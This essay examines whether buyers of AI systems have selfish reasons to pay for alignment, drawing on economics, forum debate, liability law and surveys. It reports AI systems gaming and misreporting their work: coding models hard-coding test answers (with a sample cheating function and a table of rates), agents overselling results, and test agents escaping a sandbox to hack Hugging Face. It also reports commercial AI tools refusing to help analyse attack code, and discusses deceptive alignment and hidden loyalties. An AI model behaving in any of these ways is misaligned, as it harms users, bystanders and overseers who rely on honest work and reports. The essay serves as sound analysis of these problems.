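# Do AI customers have selfish reasons to prefer aligned systems?

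## The question and the terms it needs

AI alignment is the degree to which an artificial intelligence system tries to do what people intend. Researchers mostly treat it as a technical problem, and governments increasingly treat it as something to regulate. It is also a feature of a product that people and firms buy. Other things equal, a system that lies to its buyer or fakes its work is a worse purchase than one that does not. If buyers want aligned systems for selfish reasons, the companies competing for their money have some reason to supply them even where no law requires it. The pressure to do so has to come from elsewhere if buyers don't want alignment or can't recognise it.

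### An argument about customers

The question came up in a dispute over whether the West should merge its efforts to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do nearly all the mental work humans do) into a single project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project* (2024), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, tentatively opposed a merger, mainly because it would concentrate power. The obvious risk of keeping several projects is that they race one another and skimp on safety. But Davidson and Hadshar argued that competition can also improve safety, because rivals scrutinise each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and may build safer products "to the extent that consumers desire this and can tell the difference."

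That condition matters a good deal, and commenters disputed it under the forum version, *Should there be just one western AGI project*. The researcher Aaron Scher objected that each project that builds an AGI is like a draw from an urn of aligned and misaligned systems. One misaligned system could be catastrophic, and an aligned system that arrives three months earlier gives little protection, so fewer projects would be better. Davidson answered that one responsible lab might rescue the rest, for instance by finding an alignment method that works on very capable systems and sharing it. If a lab did share such a method, Scher put the chance that it would meaningfully change the risk of catastrophe at about 75 percent. The doubt was whether a lab would share it, since doing so would give valuable intellectual property to its competitors.

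Davidson suggested that even a lab that kept its method secret might find a way to prove to the world that its AI was aligned, and so gain an economic advantage that other labs couldn't match. Scher expected little from this, comparing it to the claim that customers flock to companies with good ESG scores (ratings of a firm's environmental, social and governance conduct). A quick look at the literature had turned up only a small though notable effect on what people buy. A later study does find that better-rated firms sell more locally (*Do Consumers Care About ESG*, 2026). Scher added that hardly any customers seemed to mind the disappearance of OpenAI's safety team, and that a technical argument that one family of models is aligned and another isn't would be so complicated that fewer than 500 people, and possibly nobody, could check it.

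Davidson rejected the comparison because the customer of an aligned AI gets a better AI, while someone who buys shampoo from a firm with a good ESG score gets the same clean hair as someone who doesn't. Customers "currently have no selfish reason to care" about OpenAI's safety team. They also don't need to follow the technical argument themselves. They could defer to a regulator or a government institute that tests AI models, as people commonly do when only a few experts can judge a safety claim.

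Davidson seems right about the safety team. A safety team isn't a product feature, and much of its work may concern models that nobody can buy yet, so customers' indifference to the team is weak evidence that they would be indifferent to a chatbot that lies. The claim that customers will benefit from an aligned AI is shakier, because it depends on what the misaligned one would have done and to whom.

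The thread resumed after o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, and capable models from other companies had won many users despite telling them blatant falsehoods. A commenter on Scher's side of the argument, who had also switched to these models, reported a small-to-medium shift towards the view that companies will release misaligned systems and "consumers will complain but use them anyway." The commenter thought companies would probably reduce the lying within months, at least where users noticed it in everyday work. OpenAI had already withdrawn a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered people. These changes might make companies look responsive to their customers, but the commenter still counted the episode, on balance, as evidence against relying on consumer pressure.

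The same comment raised a problem that better-behaved chatbots would not solve. An advanced model with bad aims may behave well in everyday use because it is waiting for a chance to pursue them, which researchers call deceptive alignment. Its customers would have nothing to complain about, so the ESG comparison would fit after all.

The other side accepted these shifts in its reply but said they had little effect on the larger question, because a government-led project would not by default do much better. It still preferred two projects to one, but now also preferred two to six. Another reply defended part of the original claim. If researchers had repeatedly caught scheming AIs in the laboratory carrying out well-made plans against their makers, customers might worry that their own system would one day steal from them. They might then want a system less likely to do so, even if they had not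 first seen a run of small everyday failures.

By this point the commenters were arguing about three separate things:

- Does the buyer gain from alignment? The ESG comparison amounts to a no, or at least a "not much".
- Can the buyer tell an aligned system from a misaligned one? The figure of 500 experts and the worry about deceptive alignment both belong here.
- Does the seller get paid for it? The success of the lying models bears on this, and so does Scher's point about intellectual property.

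Answering yes to one of these questions doesn't determine the answers to the others. A buyer can be harmed by a model's lies, know about them, and still renew the subscription because the model is the best at writing code.

### Aligned with whom

"What people intend" doesn't specify which people. A system has direct alignment if it pursues the aims of the person or firm that operates it, and social alignment if it also respects everyone else's interests. Advertisements for AI products mostly promise direct alignment. Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns both kinds, since a system that seized power would be working against both its operator and the public.

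Suppose a restaurant owner tells an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself, here with access to the booking software and the web) to bring in more reservations. The agent might invent reservations to make its monthly report look good. This is a failure of direct alignment, in which the owner is the victim. It is also reward hacking, which means satisfying the letter of a task by a shortcut that defeats its purpose. Or the agent might post false reviews of the restaurant across the street without asking anyone. This is a failure of social alignment, which harms the neighbour even if the owner is content with the result.

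Now suppose the owner orders the false reviews. This is misuse, in which a person wants to do harm and the system helps. In misalignment, the system itself pursues something that its operator, or society, did not want from it. The two problems call for different remedies and, more importantly here, give customers different incentives. An owner who wants false reviews will pay more for an agent that writes them without objecting, and will regard an agent that refuses as defective.

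Misalignment also differs from incompetence, because alignment concerns what a system tries to do, but in practice the two are hard to tell apart. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI systems that oversell their work, stop before a task is complete and make up nonsensical excuses for stopping. Its author finds it hard to tell whether the systems believe the excuses. The evidence is the author's own experience, mostly with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and other people's impressions. The author warns that an unusual style of use probably makes the problems more common or more visible. Still, anyone who pays for such a system has a selfish reason to want a better one, whether or not it believes its excuses. When Davidson wrote "currently", the customers in question were using an earlier generation of models.

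### Private gains and public ones

Economists call the value that a buyer gets from a product its private benefit. An externality is a cost or benefit to someone who is neither buyer nor seller, such as the neighbour with the false reviews. Willingness to pay is the most that a buyer would pay for a product or for one of its features. A selfish buyer's willingness to pay depends only on the private benefit.

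Some invented figures show how far apart the two can be. Suppose the agent makes up twenty reservations a year, and each leaves a table empty at a cost of $50, so the owner loses $1,000. Suppose the false reviews also cost the neighbour $4,000 a year in profit, of which $1,500 goes to the owner. The owner would pay up to $1,000 a year extra for an agent that only stops inventing reservations. For an agent that also stops writing false reviews, the owner would want a $500 discount, since the switch saves $1,000 but loses $1,500. Yet the two restaurants together would be $3,500 better off with this fully aligned agent. The amount the owner will pay for alignment can therefore be positive, zero or negative, depending on which misbehaviour it removes.

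The owner might not pay even the $1,000, because they must first notice the loss, and an invented reservation looks exactly like a diner who failed to turn up. An owner who blames the diners will pay nothing to be rid of the fault. Owners also weigh alignment against everything else a product offers. If a second agent invents just as many reservations but brings in $3,000 more in real profit than the honest one, then at the same price the owner is $2,000 better off with the second agent. It is consistent for the owner to complain about the empty tables and still keep that agent. The popularity of capable models that lie can be read the same way. It shows that many buyers valued honesty at less than the gap in capability, but not that they valued it at nothing.

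The maker of the honest agent can charge up to $1,000 more only while nobody else sells one. Once rivals can make one too, competition pushes the extra charge down towards the added cost of making an agent honest, and restaurant owners keep the difference. A company therefore has less reason to spend heavily on working out how to make agents honest.

Some benefits of alignment are public goods, meaning that one person's use does not use them up and nobody can be excluded from them. Street lighting is a common example. A lower risk of an AI catastrophe is a public good because everyone benefits from it, including people who bought the cheapest and least safe system on the market. Each buyer can therefore leave others to pay for safer systems, which economists call free riding. The restaurant owner may care a great deal about avoiding a catastrophe, but one restaurant's subscription has almost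 no effect on the risk, so even a well-informed owner has little selfish reason to pay extra to reduce it.

Published alignment research can be a public good too, because any number of labs can apply the method without paying for it. A secret method meets only half of the definition, because its owner can exclude others, which is what makes it worth money. Davidson's two hopes for the responsible lab therefore conflict. If the lab keeps its method secret, it can charge for it, but its rivals go on drawing from Scher's urn. Sharing the method may make every lab's systems safer, but the lab then gives up the advantage that proof of alignment would have given it.

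### When a buyer can judge

Whether a buyer can tell good from bad depends partly on timing, and economists sort the qualities of goods accordingly.

A search good is one whose quality the buyer can judge before paying. A table is an example, at least in its size and colour. Buyers can also check some features of an AI system before paying, such as its price and whether it accepts photographs. They can check little of what people mean by alignment this way.

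An experience good is one whose quality the buyer learns by using it, such as a restaurant meal. A coding assistant is also an experience good when it reports that a program is finished, because the customer soon finds out if the program does not run. Buyers' experience disciplines sellers reasonably well when purchases are frequent and a single failure does little harm, because a disappointed customer can switch to another seller. It does much less to prevent a failure that happens once and ruins the customer, and nothing to prevent one that ruins everyone.

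A credence good is one whose quality the buyer can't judge even after using it. A driver whose mechanic replaces the brake pads rarely knows whether the old ones would have lasted another year. Much of the work people now ask of AI systems is a credence good, such as a long research report that the customer lacks the time or training to check. If the system has oversold its work, in the way the Redwood author describes, the customer may act on the report and never discover the fault. Forethought describes a more serious case, secret loyalties, which are undetected biases in an AI system towards the interests of its developer or some small group. An assistant with a secret loyalty might give advice that slightly favours its developer for years, and each piece of advice could still look sensible.

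One product can fall into all three classes. The restaurant owner can compare booking agents' prices before choosing one, will learn within weeks whether it answers customers politely, and may never find out about the invented reservations.

People usually buy credence goods by trusting someone who can judge what they can't, and Davidson's answer about regulators and testing institutes relies on that trust. It is a good answer if 500 people in the world can check the argument that a model is aligned, since a testing institute needs to hire only a few of them. If the number is zero, which was Scher's lower figure, the institute would have nobody to hire.

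## Who gains when an AI system is aligned

A buyer has a selfish reason to pay for an AI system's alignment only if misalignment would leave that buyer worse off. This is true even if the buyer can judge the system perfectly. Misalignment often harms someone else, and the buyer's incentive then depends on who that is.

### Direct and social alignment

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguished direct alignment, with the operator's goals, from social alignment, with society's goals, because researchers often wrote about aligning AI with "our" goals without explaining who "we" were. Only social alignment takes externalities, the effects on other people, into account. The difference would vanish if operators cared as much about strangers as about themselves, because a system that did what they wanted would then consider everyone else too. Most people care about strangers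 a little, but not that much, so the difference remains.

Direct alignment can fail because operators haven't worked out what they want, because they don't manage to convey it, or because the system carries it out badly. In one of Korinek and Balwit's examples, a man tells his phone's assistant to "call Jon" at eleven at night, meaning his brother Jonathan, and the call wakes his boss. The mistake hurts him as well as his boss, so he would presumably pay something for an assistant that interpreted such requests correctly.

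A failure of direct alignment can hurt other people more than the customer, as one of Korinek and Balwit's examples shows. Ted builds a program to screen job applications and leaves out applicants' race because he wants to avoid bias. The program infers race from names, addresses and schools, and reproduces the bias in past hiring. This is a failure of direct alignment because Ted did not want it, but the rejected applicants bear most of the loss. How much Ted would pay to fix the program depends on his conscience and on the law.

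In another of Korinek and Balwit's examples, Mark builds a system that recommends posts on a social network to keep people on the site, and it increases political polarisation. They class this as a failure of direct alignment if Mark is dismayed, and of social alignment if he sees the effect and carries on. The public suffers the same harm either way. To predict what a selfish customer will pay for, we therefore need to ask who is harmed as well as whose goals the system missed.

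A socially aligned system can still harm some people. If the restaurant owner's agent wins diners by answering enquiries faster than the neighbour does, the neighbour loses money, but society allows such competition and mostly welcomes it. Korinek and Balwit count a system as socially misaligned only when it acts against preferences that society broadly shares. People disagree on many questions, and no voting method turns their disagreements into one consistent ranking, so the system has no social standard to meet on those questions. False reviews are easier to judge because hardly anyone defends them.

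Korinek and Balwit suspect that social alignment "may be an afterthought" for a system's creator, whose main aim is a system that does what the creator wants. An operator may also be unaware of the harm to others and have little reason to look for it. This differs from the ignorance of someone who buys a credence good, such as a long research report, and can't find out whether it is accurate despite wanting to know. An owner whose agent smears a neighbour might find out in an afternoon, but would gain nothing by it.

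### Where the loss falls

The simplest failures hurt the user. For example, an agent asked to tidy up a computer might delete a folder the user needed. If an agent has a 1 percent chance each month of causing a $500 loss this way, it costs its user $5 a month on average. An informed user would therefore pay about $5 a month extra for an agent without the fault, or a bit more if they dislike risk. This amount does not depend on what anyone else buys. Users don't always object to failures that hurt them, such as sycophancy, but they do want to avoid failures like the deleted folder.

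Other failures hurt people who had no part in the purchase. When an image generator makes a fake intimate picture of a real person at a user's request, direct alignment is perfect. The victim is the person in the picture, who can't take their business elsewhere because they were never a customer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment of general-purpose AI by an international group of experts, uses this case as an example of market failure. The victim suffers psychological and social harm that isn't included in the cost of developing the product. The report also says that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are spread across many people, arrive late or are hard to trace to their source.

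A company can be in the same position. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with weaker safeguards than it puts on its public products, and agents running on an unreleased research model did most of the damage. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were largely trying to cheat on the test by finding its answers elsewhere. This was reward hacking, and the agents happened to look for the answers at Hugging Face.

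OpenAI also reported that the events did not affect its customers' data or its products. A customer who cared only about the service they paid for had no reason to complain, while an outside company had to deal with intruders on its servers. The agents also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, and OpenAI locked away the research model and delayed some of its training. OpenAI therefore had a selfish reason to prevent a repeat, even though nothing in its customers' service gave them one.

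Customers may have had an indirect selfish reason to prefer an aligned system. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a less advanced model than the unreleased one, also took part, and copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. A customer might reasonably suspect that a model that breaks into another company to raise its test score will also cut corners on paid work. This would give bystanders some protection, because buyers would see harm to bystanders as a warning that they could be harmed too. It works only when the same tendency causes both kinds of harm. For example, if an image generator makes fake intimate pictures on request, people who use it for landscapes have no reason to expect worse results.

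TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) reports that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, commercial AI tools refused to process the code because they could not distinguish an investigation from an attack. The company instead used GLM 5.2, an open model it could run on its own machines, to review more than 17,000 of the agents' actions. Such refusals are meant to protect bystanders and may well save other companies from being hacked, but they were a defect to a customer trying to get work done.

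### The customer who would die too

In the most extreme case, a misaligned AI causes a catastrophe that hurts everyone, including its customers. A customer who could die along with everyone else seems to have about as strong a selfish reason as possible to prefer an aligned system, so private and public interests appear to coincide.

Customers have a selfish reason to want to avoid a catastrophe, but they face the same temptation to free ride as the restaurant owner. A hypothetical example shows how large that temptation is. A billion users could each switch to a safer AI system at a cost of $240, perhaps because it is slower or more expensive. Each switch would cut the chance of a catastrophe that would kill everyone by one in a trillion. The example values each life at $10 million, roughly the figure US policymakers use, according to *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential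 Risk?* (Jones, 2025).

One switch is then worth a trillionth of $10 million, or $0.00001, to the person who makes it. It is worth the same to everyone else on Earth, so across eight billion people it does about $80,000 worth of good. A selfish user will not make it, though, because it costs them $240 and they receive only $0.00001 of that benefit. If all billion users switched, the risk would fall by one in a thousand and every person alive would gain $10,000, leaving each user $9,760 better off after paying for the switch. But a user who held out while the others switched would gain almost exactly $10,000 and keep the $240.

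The figures are invented, and a life value taken from the United States is probably too high for most of the world, but the conclusion holds even if they change a lot. A single switch would have to cut the risk of catastrophe by 24 million times as much to pay for itself. Avoiding the agent's monthly risk of a $500 loss is worth $60 a year to its user, so a $240 switch would pay for itself after four years, or in the first year if the risk were somewhat larger. A buyer therefore plausibly has reason to pay more for a better product to avoid ordinary unreliability, but not to reduce their own share of a catastrophe.

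A small amount of altruism would change the answer. A user who gave each stranger's life 0.3 percent of the weight they gave their own would value the switch at about $240, which might be enough to justify making it. Many people would say they care about strangers at least that much. Few choose products accordingly, perhaps because hardly anyone adds up a tiny benefit over eight billion people and because nobody can observe a one-in-a-trillion change.

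People as a group have a selfish reason to spend heavily on reducing AI risk, though the arguments for this spending don't give any one customer a reason to change subscriptions. At $10 million a life, Jones calculates, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's output per head in the United States. Americans in effect gave up about 4 percent of a year's output during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a risk of death of roughly 0.3 percent. In most of the scenarios in his economic model, Jones finds that spending at least 1 percent of output a year on reducing AI risk is justified even if future generations count for nothing. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes in general, without relying on longtermism,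 the view that gives great moral weight to the distant future.

The arithmetic also depends on every switch helping by the same amount. The economist Scott Barrett calls a public good of this kind an "aggregate effort" good, and his example is the fight against climate change. With a "weakest link" good, such as the eradication of a disease, the outcome depends on whoever does least. Scher's picture of labs drawing systems from an urn, any one of which could be catastrophic, is closer to a weakest-link good. If any misaligned system still in use could cause the catastrophe, one buyer's switch achieves nothing until all the others have switched too, and the selfish reason to switch is even weaker.

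The research group AI Impacts (2016) applied Barrett's classification to advanced AI in a world where governments lead its development. It compared the technical work of making such a system safe to asteroid defence, a "single best effort" good that one country might find worth supplying for everybody. Refraining from a race to build the system first, or from seizing its benefits, required "mutual restraint", which is much harder to secure because each country gains by abandoning it.

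A government can also change the balance of costs and benefits because it decides for many people at once. If a country of 300 million people required its 100 million users to switch, the risk in the example would fall by one in ten thousand. That is worth $1,000 to each citizen, or $300 billion in total, at a cost of $24 billion. The country would gain by acting alone, even if the rest of the world benefited without switching. Economists call an actor with that much at stake a privileged group. Individual customers and even very large companies have far less at stake. Such a company might pay $240 million to move a million users, for a reduction in risk worth $10 to each of its shareholders.

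The same argument is stronger for developers. A company that trains a leading model may change the risk considerably, and its staff would die with everyone else. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one anonymous expert explains why this might still not be enough. A developer that wins the race stands to gain trillions of dollars, and if it causes human extinction instead, nobody will be left to hold it liable. Every other developer also endangers its employees, so its own caution removes only part of the threat to them.

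### Three things that people call a public good

People who call AI safety a public good may mean different things. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) distinguish public goods from club goods, such as paywalled academic journals, which many people can use at once but which the supplier can withhold from those who don't pay. They expect markets to supply too little AI safety because a company pays the whole cost of a safety measure but gets only part of the benefit. Their argument best fits lower catastrophic risk, the good in the switching example.

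Safety research is a public good only once it is published, and a lab may have reasons to keep it secret beyond the ones Davidson and Scher discussed. Blomquist and colleagues point out that some safety work also makes systems more capable, so publishing it gives rivals better technology as well as safer technology. Publication also doesn't guarantee that anyone applies the results. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of expert agreement, notes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and concludes that better methods will not be enough unless developers also have stronger incentives to use them. Paying for more safety research may therefore do little to get a buyer a safer product.

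The safety of a single AI product is mostly a club good, because many customers can use the model at once but the company that sells it can refuse access to anyone who doesn't pay. When a booking agent stops inventing reservations, for example, the restaurant owner who pays for it keeps the benefit. Blomquist and colleagues compare the basic safety and reliability of AI systems to clean air, but that comparison doesn't fit a product like this. Companies regularly sell club goods at a profit, so the concern that markets undersupply public goods is no reason to expect them to undersupply product safety.

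Most real products benefit both the buyer and other people. A safer coding agent might save its user from losing files and also be a little less likely to damage a stranger's server. The buyer pays for the first benefit, while the stranger gets the second for free. How much this protects strangers depends on whether the same engineering produces both benefits, and a developer can often separate them. For example, it might train an agent intensively to avoid damaging its user's files but put much less work into protecting other people's.

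### Whether the law already deals with it

Someone might accept all this and still see nothing special about AI. Factories pollute rivers, lorries make noise, and bad drivers injure pedestrians. Societies deal with such harms through lawsuits, regulations, taxes and criminal penalties. If these work for AI too, customers don't need to care about third parties, because the law will make them or their suppliers pay for the harm.

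The objection is partly right, because a rule that makes operators pay for harm turns an externality into a private cost and gives them a selfish reason to prefer aligned systems that they would otherwise lack. In the restaurant example, the false reviews cost the neighbour $4,000 and brought the owner $1,500. If the neighbour could sue for the whole $4,000, the reviews would stop being worth it to the owner once the chance of having to pay rose above 37.5 percent. The owner would then pay extra for an agent that never wrote them. Korinek and Balwit likewise argue that existing law gives AI systems a default level of social alignment, because the people and firms that operate them must already obey it. They also suggest taxes where an activity does some harm but a ban would go too far.

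How well this works depends on the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that victims of AI can already bring claims under existing law, but it is unclear whether that law suits general-purpose AI. Tracing a harm to a particular design choice is difficult, partly because developers don't publish everything about how they manage risk. Responsibility is also divided among the company that trained the model, the company that built an application on it, the company that deployed the application, and the user. The victim may live in a different country from all of them. Agents that act with little human oversight make responsibility harder to assign.

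By these standards, the Hugging Face incident was an easy case. The victim was a capable technology company, and the developer identified itself and published a detailed account. Even so, Hugging Face did not go to court first. TechSpot reported at the end of July that its chief executive, Clément Delangue, had asked OpenAI for full records of what the agents had done and for $100 million of computing power for researchers to build defences.

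Two months later, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a New York nonprofit, asked a California court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computer systems without permission (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). The group sought no damages, and Hugging Face was not a party to the suit. The nonprofit argued that it had a right to sue because it had diverted staff and money to deal with the hack. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

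The complaint relies in part on a California statute, AB 316, which stops a company from defending itself by arguing that its AI caused the harm on its own. That closes what might have been a large loophole for autonomous agents, but it doesn't help a victim who can't find out whose agent it was. Someone who discovers a fake intimate picture of themselves online may not know who made it or with which product, and someone who lost a job because of a biased screening program may not know one was used.

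Law also tends to lag behind technology. Korinek and Balwit give the example of surveillance. Watching people used to take so much labour that governments reserved it for their most important targets, so nobody needed a law against watching everyone. AI made mass surveillance cheap, and the old rules did not cover it. A company also can't take account of a harm it doesn't foresee, however large the damages would be. AI's long-term effects are hard to predict, so some of the danger comes from ignorance, which calls for research more than penalties.

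If a catastrophe is large enough, damages can't work at all, for the reason the anonymous expert gave, but a government can still regulate in advance. So law can supply the missing incentive when a harm has an identifiable victim, a traceable cause and a solvent defendant, and it works less well the further a harm is from meeting those conditions. Economists have modelled how much the threat of liability would make developers spend on safety.

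### The same people as buyers and as citizens

If buyers weigh only private benefits, they should pay something for features that help them and close to nothing for features that help everyone. *Consumers Are Willing to Pay a Price for Explainable, But Not for Green AI* (König, Wurster and Siewert, 2021) reports a German conjoint survey on personal AI assistants that comes close to testing this. In a conjoint survey, people choose between hypothetical products with different features and prices, and researchers use many such choices to estimate how much each feature matters. For instance, someone might choose an assistant that explains its recommendations over a cheaper one that doesn't, until the price difference grows too large.

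The journal version, published in 2022, drew on more than 1,000 respondents in Germany. They valued an assistant that could explain its advice but hardly cared how much energy it used. One would expect this from selfish buyers, because an explanation helps the user decide whether to follow the advice, while the damage from energy use falls on everybody. But respondents valued explanations only slightly, and a minor cost was enough to cancel that value.

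König and colleagues concluded that consumer demand would do little to bring about explainable and sustainable AI, and that regulation was needed. The case for regulation is stronger for energy use than for explanations. The market has failed if buyers ignore energy use because the harm falls on other people, but buyers who decline to pay for explanations may simply not find them worth the money. Forcing everyone to buy them would need another justification, such as a benefit to third parties or evidence that buyers underrate them. Neither explainability nor sustainability is the same as alignment, and the respondents judged assistants before chatbots such as ChatGPT arrived. The study is therefore better evidence about how buyers treat private and public benefits than about what they would now pay for an honest agent.

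People answer differently when asked about rules. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) used the same technique in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents chose between hypothetical proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied in whether they put innovation or safety first, whether government or technology firms would be in charge, and whether the rules would be national or international.

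Respondents chose proposals that put safety first about 56 percent of the time, and proposals that put innovation first about 44 percent. This 12-point difference was roughly four times the effect of either of the other two features. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States and weaker in India. Respondents in China also chose safety more often, but the difference was not statistically significant. The preference was stronger among people who thought AI risky or unpredictable, or who expected it to affect them personally. It was weaker among people with a good education, a high income and a managerial or professional job, who are presumably more likely to choose the AI systems that companies buy.

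The two studies covered different questions, so the contrast between them is only suggestive. A respondent who thinks about AI in warfare isn't imagining a purchase. Still, a person can consistently ignore a public benefit when shopping and vote for it later. In the switching example, a selfish user refuses to pay $240 for a benefit of $0.00001, but should vote for a law that makes all billion users pay, because the law would bring that user $10,000. However, Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents did not have to weigh safety against a price, so we can't tell from their answers how many would still vote for the law if they knew about the $240.

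## Whether the market rewards alignment that buyers can see

Customers have the most power over AI companies when a misaligned system hurts the person who pays for it and that person can find out. The optimistic argument about AI markets starts from such cases. It has four steps:

1. A misaligned system is a worse product for its buyer.
2. Buyers notice.
3. Buyers who notice pay less or move to a rival.
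4. Developers respond by making their systems more aligned.

Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told WIRED in December 2025, "No one says 'we want a less safe product'."

A broader version of this argument applies to every product. Companies that don't give customers what they want lose business to companies that do, and it is hard to see why AI companies would be exempt. On this view, customers and the law will shape how AI systems behave much more than their developers' personal values will. This pressure would last if AI improves gradually, with no single moment at which one team builds the first AGI, because developers would have to sell each new system to customers who can compare it with the previous one.

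Some safety work clearly pays for itself. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. This is expensive, but it makes a model better behaved and much easier to sell. People in AI safety call such a measure an alignment windfall, as opposed to an alignment tax, which makes a system safer but loses its developer money. If companies mostly adopt measures that pay off within a year, one way to make AI safer is to find more windfalls and tell companies about them.

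Each step of the argument has a weak point. A misaligned system is a worse product for the buyer only if it harms the buyer, and the false reviews and the fake intimate pictures harm other people. Buyers may not notice a rare fault. Those who do notice need a better system to switch to, and they may not have many choices because few companies can afford to train a leading model.

The last step worries alignment researchers most, because a developer can also respond by making a system merely look aligned. Customers complain about the faults they see, and training on people's ratings removes the faults that raters can see. A company that works hard to prevent embarrassing chatbot transcripts may do nothing about deceptive alignment. The market would then fund research that companies were going to do anyway, and problems with no commercial payoff would stay neglected.

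### Permission to sell

Another argument for commercial incentives doesn't depend on how observant buyers are. In early 2023, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *Want to win the AGI race?* that alignment could become the "binding constraint" on deploying AGI, meaning the thing that a company runs short of first. He reasoned that society would not let a company deploy a system that many people thought had a 10 percent chance of destroying humanity, and that a company couldn't use a model across the economy if it couldn't reliably stop the model from breaking the law.

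Current alignment methods depend on human supervision, and people can't supervise a model whose work they can't follow, such as 100,000 lines of complicated code. A company that wants to win the race therefore needs an alignment method convincing enough to produce a broad consensus that its system is safe. Aschenbrenner added that alignment would be very valuable commercially even if this barrier appeared in only half of possible futures.

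This pressure comes mostly from governments, journalists, employees and company boards. A developer could face it even if no customer asked about alignment, so most of the objections to relying on buyers don't apply to this argument. But the argument holds only if society reacts strongly and to the right things. Aschenbrenner expected the reaction to be intense and badly run, like the response to Covid-19.

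Events since then support the argument only in part. The Hugging Face break-in led OpenAI to hold back a powerful research model. But Aschenbrenner also warned that ambiguity about safety could be fatal to a company's plans, and so far it hasn't been. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that its models would cause catastrophic harm by behaving in unintended ways from "very low" to "low". The company explains on its Transparency Hub, a public summary of its safety tests, that incidents during cybersecurity testing had made it less certain (Anthropic 2026). This does not refute Aschenbrenner, because a low risk is well below 10 percent, but Anthropic's greater doubt did not stop it from selling its models, and by October it had released four more.

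### How a coding agent cheats

The ordinary version of the optimistic argument should be strongest for coding agents, because their customers are often programmers who use them every day and can read what they produce.

Developers train these agents partly by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a programming task, a computer runs tests on the result, and code that passes earns a reward, which makes similar behaviour more likely in future. The trouble is that code can pass a test without doing the job. Suppose a restaurant wants a function that adds a tip to a bill, and the only test checks that dishes of $20 and $30 with a 10 percent tip come to $55:

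```python
# What the restaurant wanted
def bill(prices, tip_rate):
    return round(sum(prices) * (1 + tip_rate), 2)

# What a cheating agent might write
def bill(prices, tip_rate):
    if prices == [20, 30] and tip_rate == 0.10:
        return 55.00          # the answer the test expects
    return sum(prices)        # every other bill: no tip
```

Both versions pass, but with the second, a table that orders $40 and $60 worth of food pays $100 instead of $110. Programmers call this special-casing, a form of reward hacking.

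Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, sometimes did this. In the system card, which reports its tests of the model, Anthropic traced the habit to reward hacking during training. The model usually made several honest attempts first. After repeated failures, it might write the expected answers into its code or edit the tests to match its faulty code. It often marked the special case with a comment, so a customer who read the code had a fair chance of spotting it.

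Even so, user testing did not find the problem because, Anthropic said, the behaviour was rare in normal use and mostly appeared after several failed attempts at particular kinds of task. Automated classifiers, which scan records of the model's work for suspicious patterns, found it in the training data. Anthropic reduced the problem before launch but did not eliminate it. It left some of the work of catching the fault to customers, advising them to tell the model explicitly to write general solutions and to watch for unexpected changes to test files.

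Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 gives a fuller example. The researchers asked for a function that calculates integrals and planted an error in one of the four tests, which expected about 0.15 when the right answer was about 0.84. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a correct solution, could not make the faulty test pass, and then hard-coded the expected answers for all four. Its closing summary mentioned "special cases" in the third item of a cheerful list. When the researchers told it not to hard-code answers and to report any incorrect test, it still hard-coded the wrong answer for the faulty test. Without that instruction, Claude Opus 4 also hard-coded the faulty test's answer, though it said that the expected value looked wrong. With the instruction, it kept the correct code and reported the error.

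### From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the models of 2026

The habit became much less common over the following months. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that the two Claude 4 models hard-coded answers 67 and 69 percent less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged across its tests. In September it tested all its recent models again on a harder set of tasks, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives these rates of cheating:

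| Model | Coding tasks that had tempted earlier models | Impossible tasks | Impossible tasks, with an instruction not to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64% | 85% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 16% | 85% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14% | 70% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 14% | 80% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1% | 53% | 20% |

An impossible task contains a hidden obstacle, such as a faulty test, so the model can only give up or cheat. Anthropic designed all these evaluations to provoke cheating, and the rates of cheating are far higher than customers would see in ordinary work.

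The results are mostly good news for buyers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never cheated on tasks it could have solved honestly, but it cheated on about half of those it couldn't. A few sentences of instruction cut that to a fifth. Buyers can add these instructions for free, which limits what they would pay for a model that doesn't need them.

The cheating had also changed form. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 more often wrote tests that checked a stand-in instead of the real program, or worked around a bug without fixing it. It could also be overconfident about its code and not critical enough of its work, and Anthropic had no test that reliably measured how common this was. The most obvious form of cheating fell fastest, which is roughly what we would expect if systems merely looked aligned. It could equally have happened because the developer fixed the easiest faults first.

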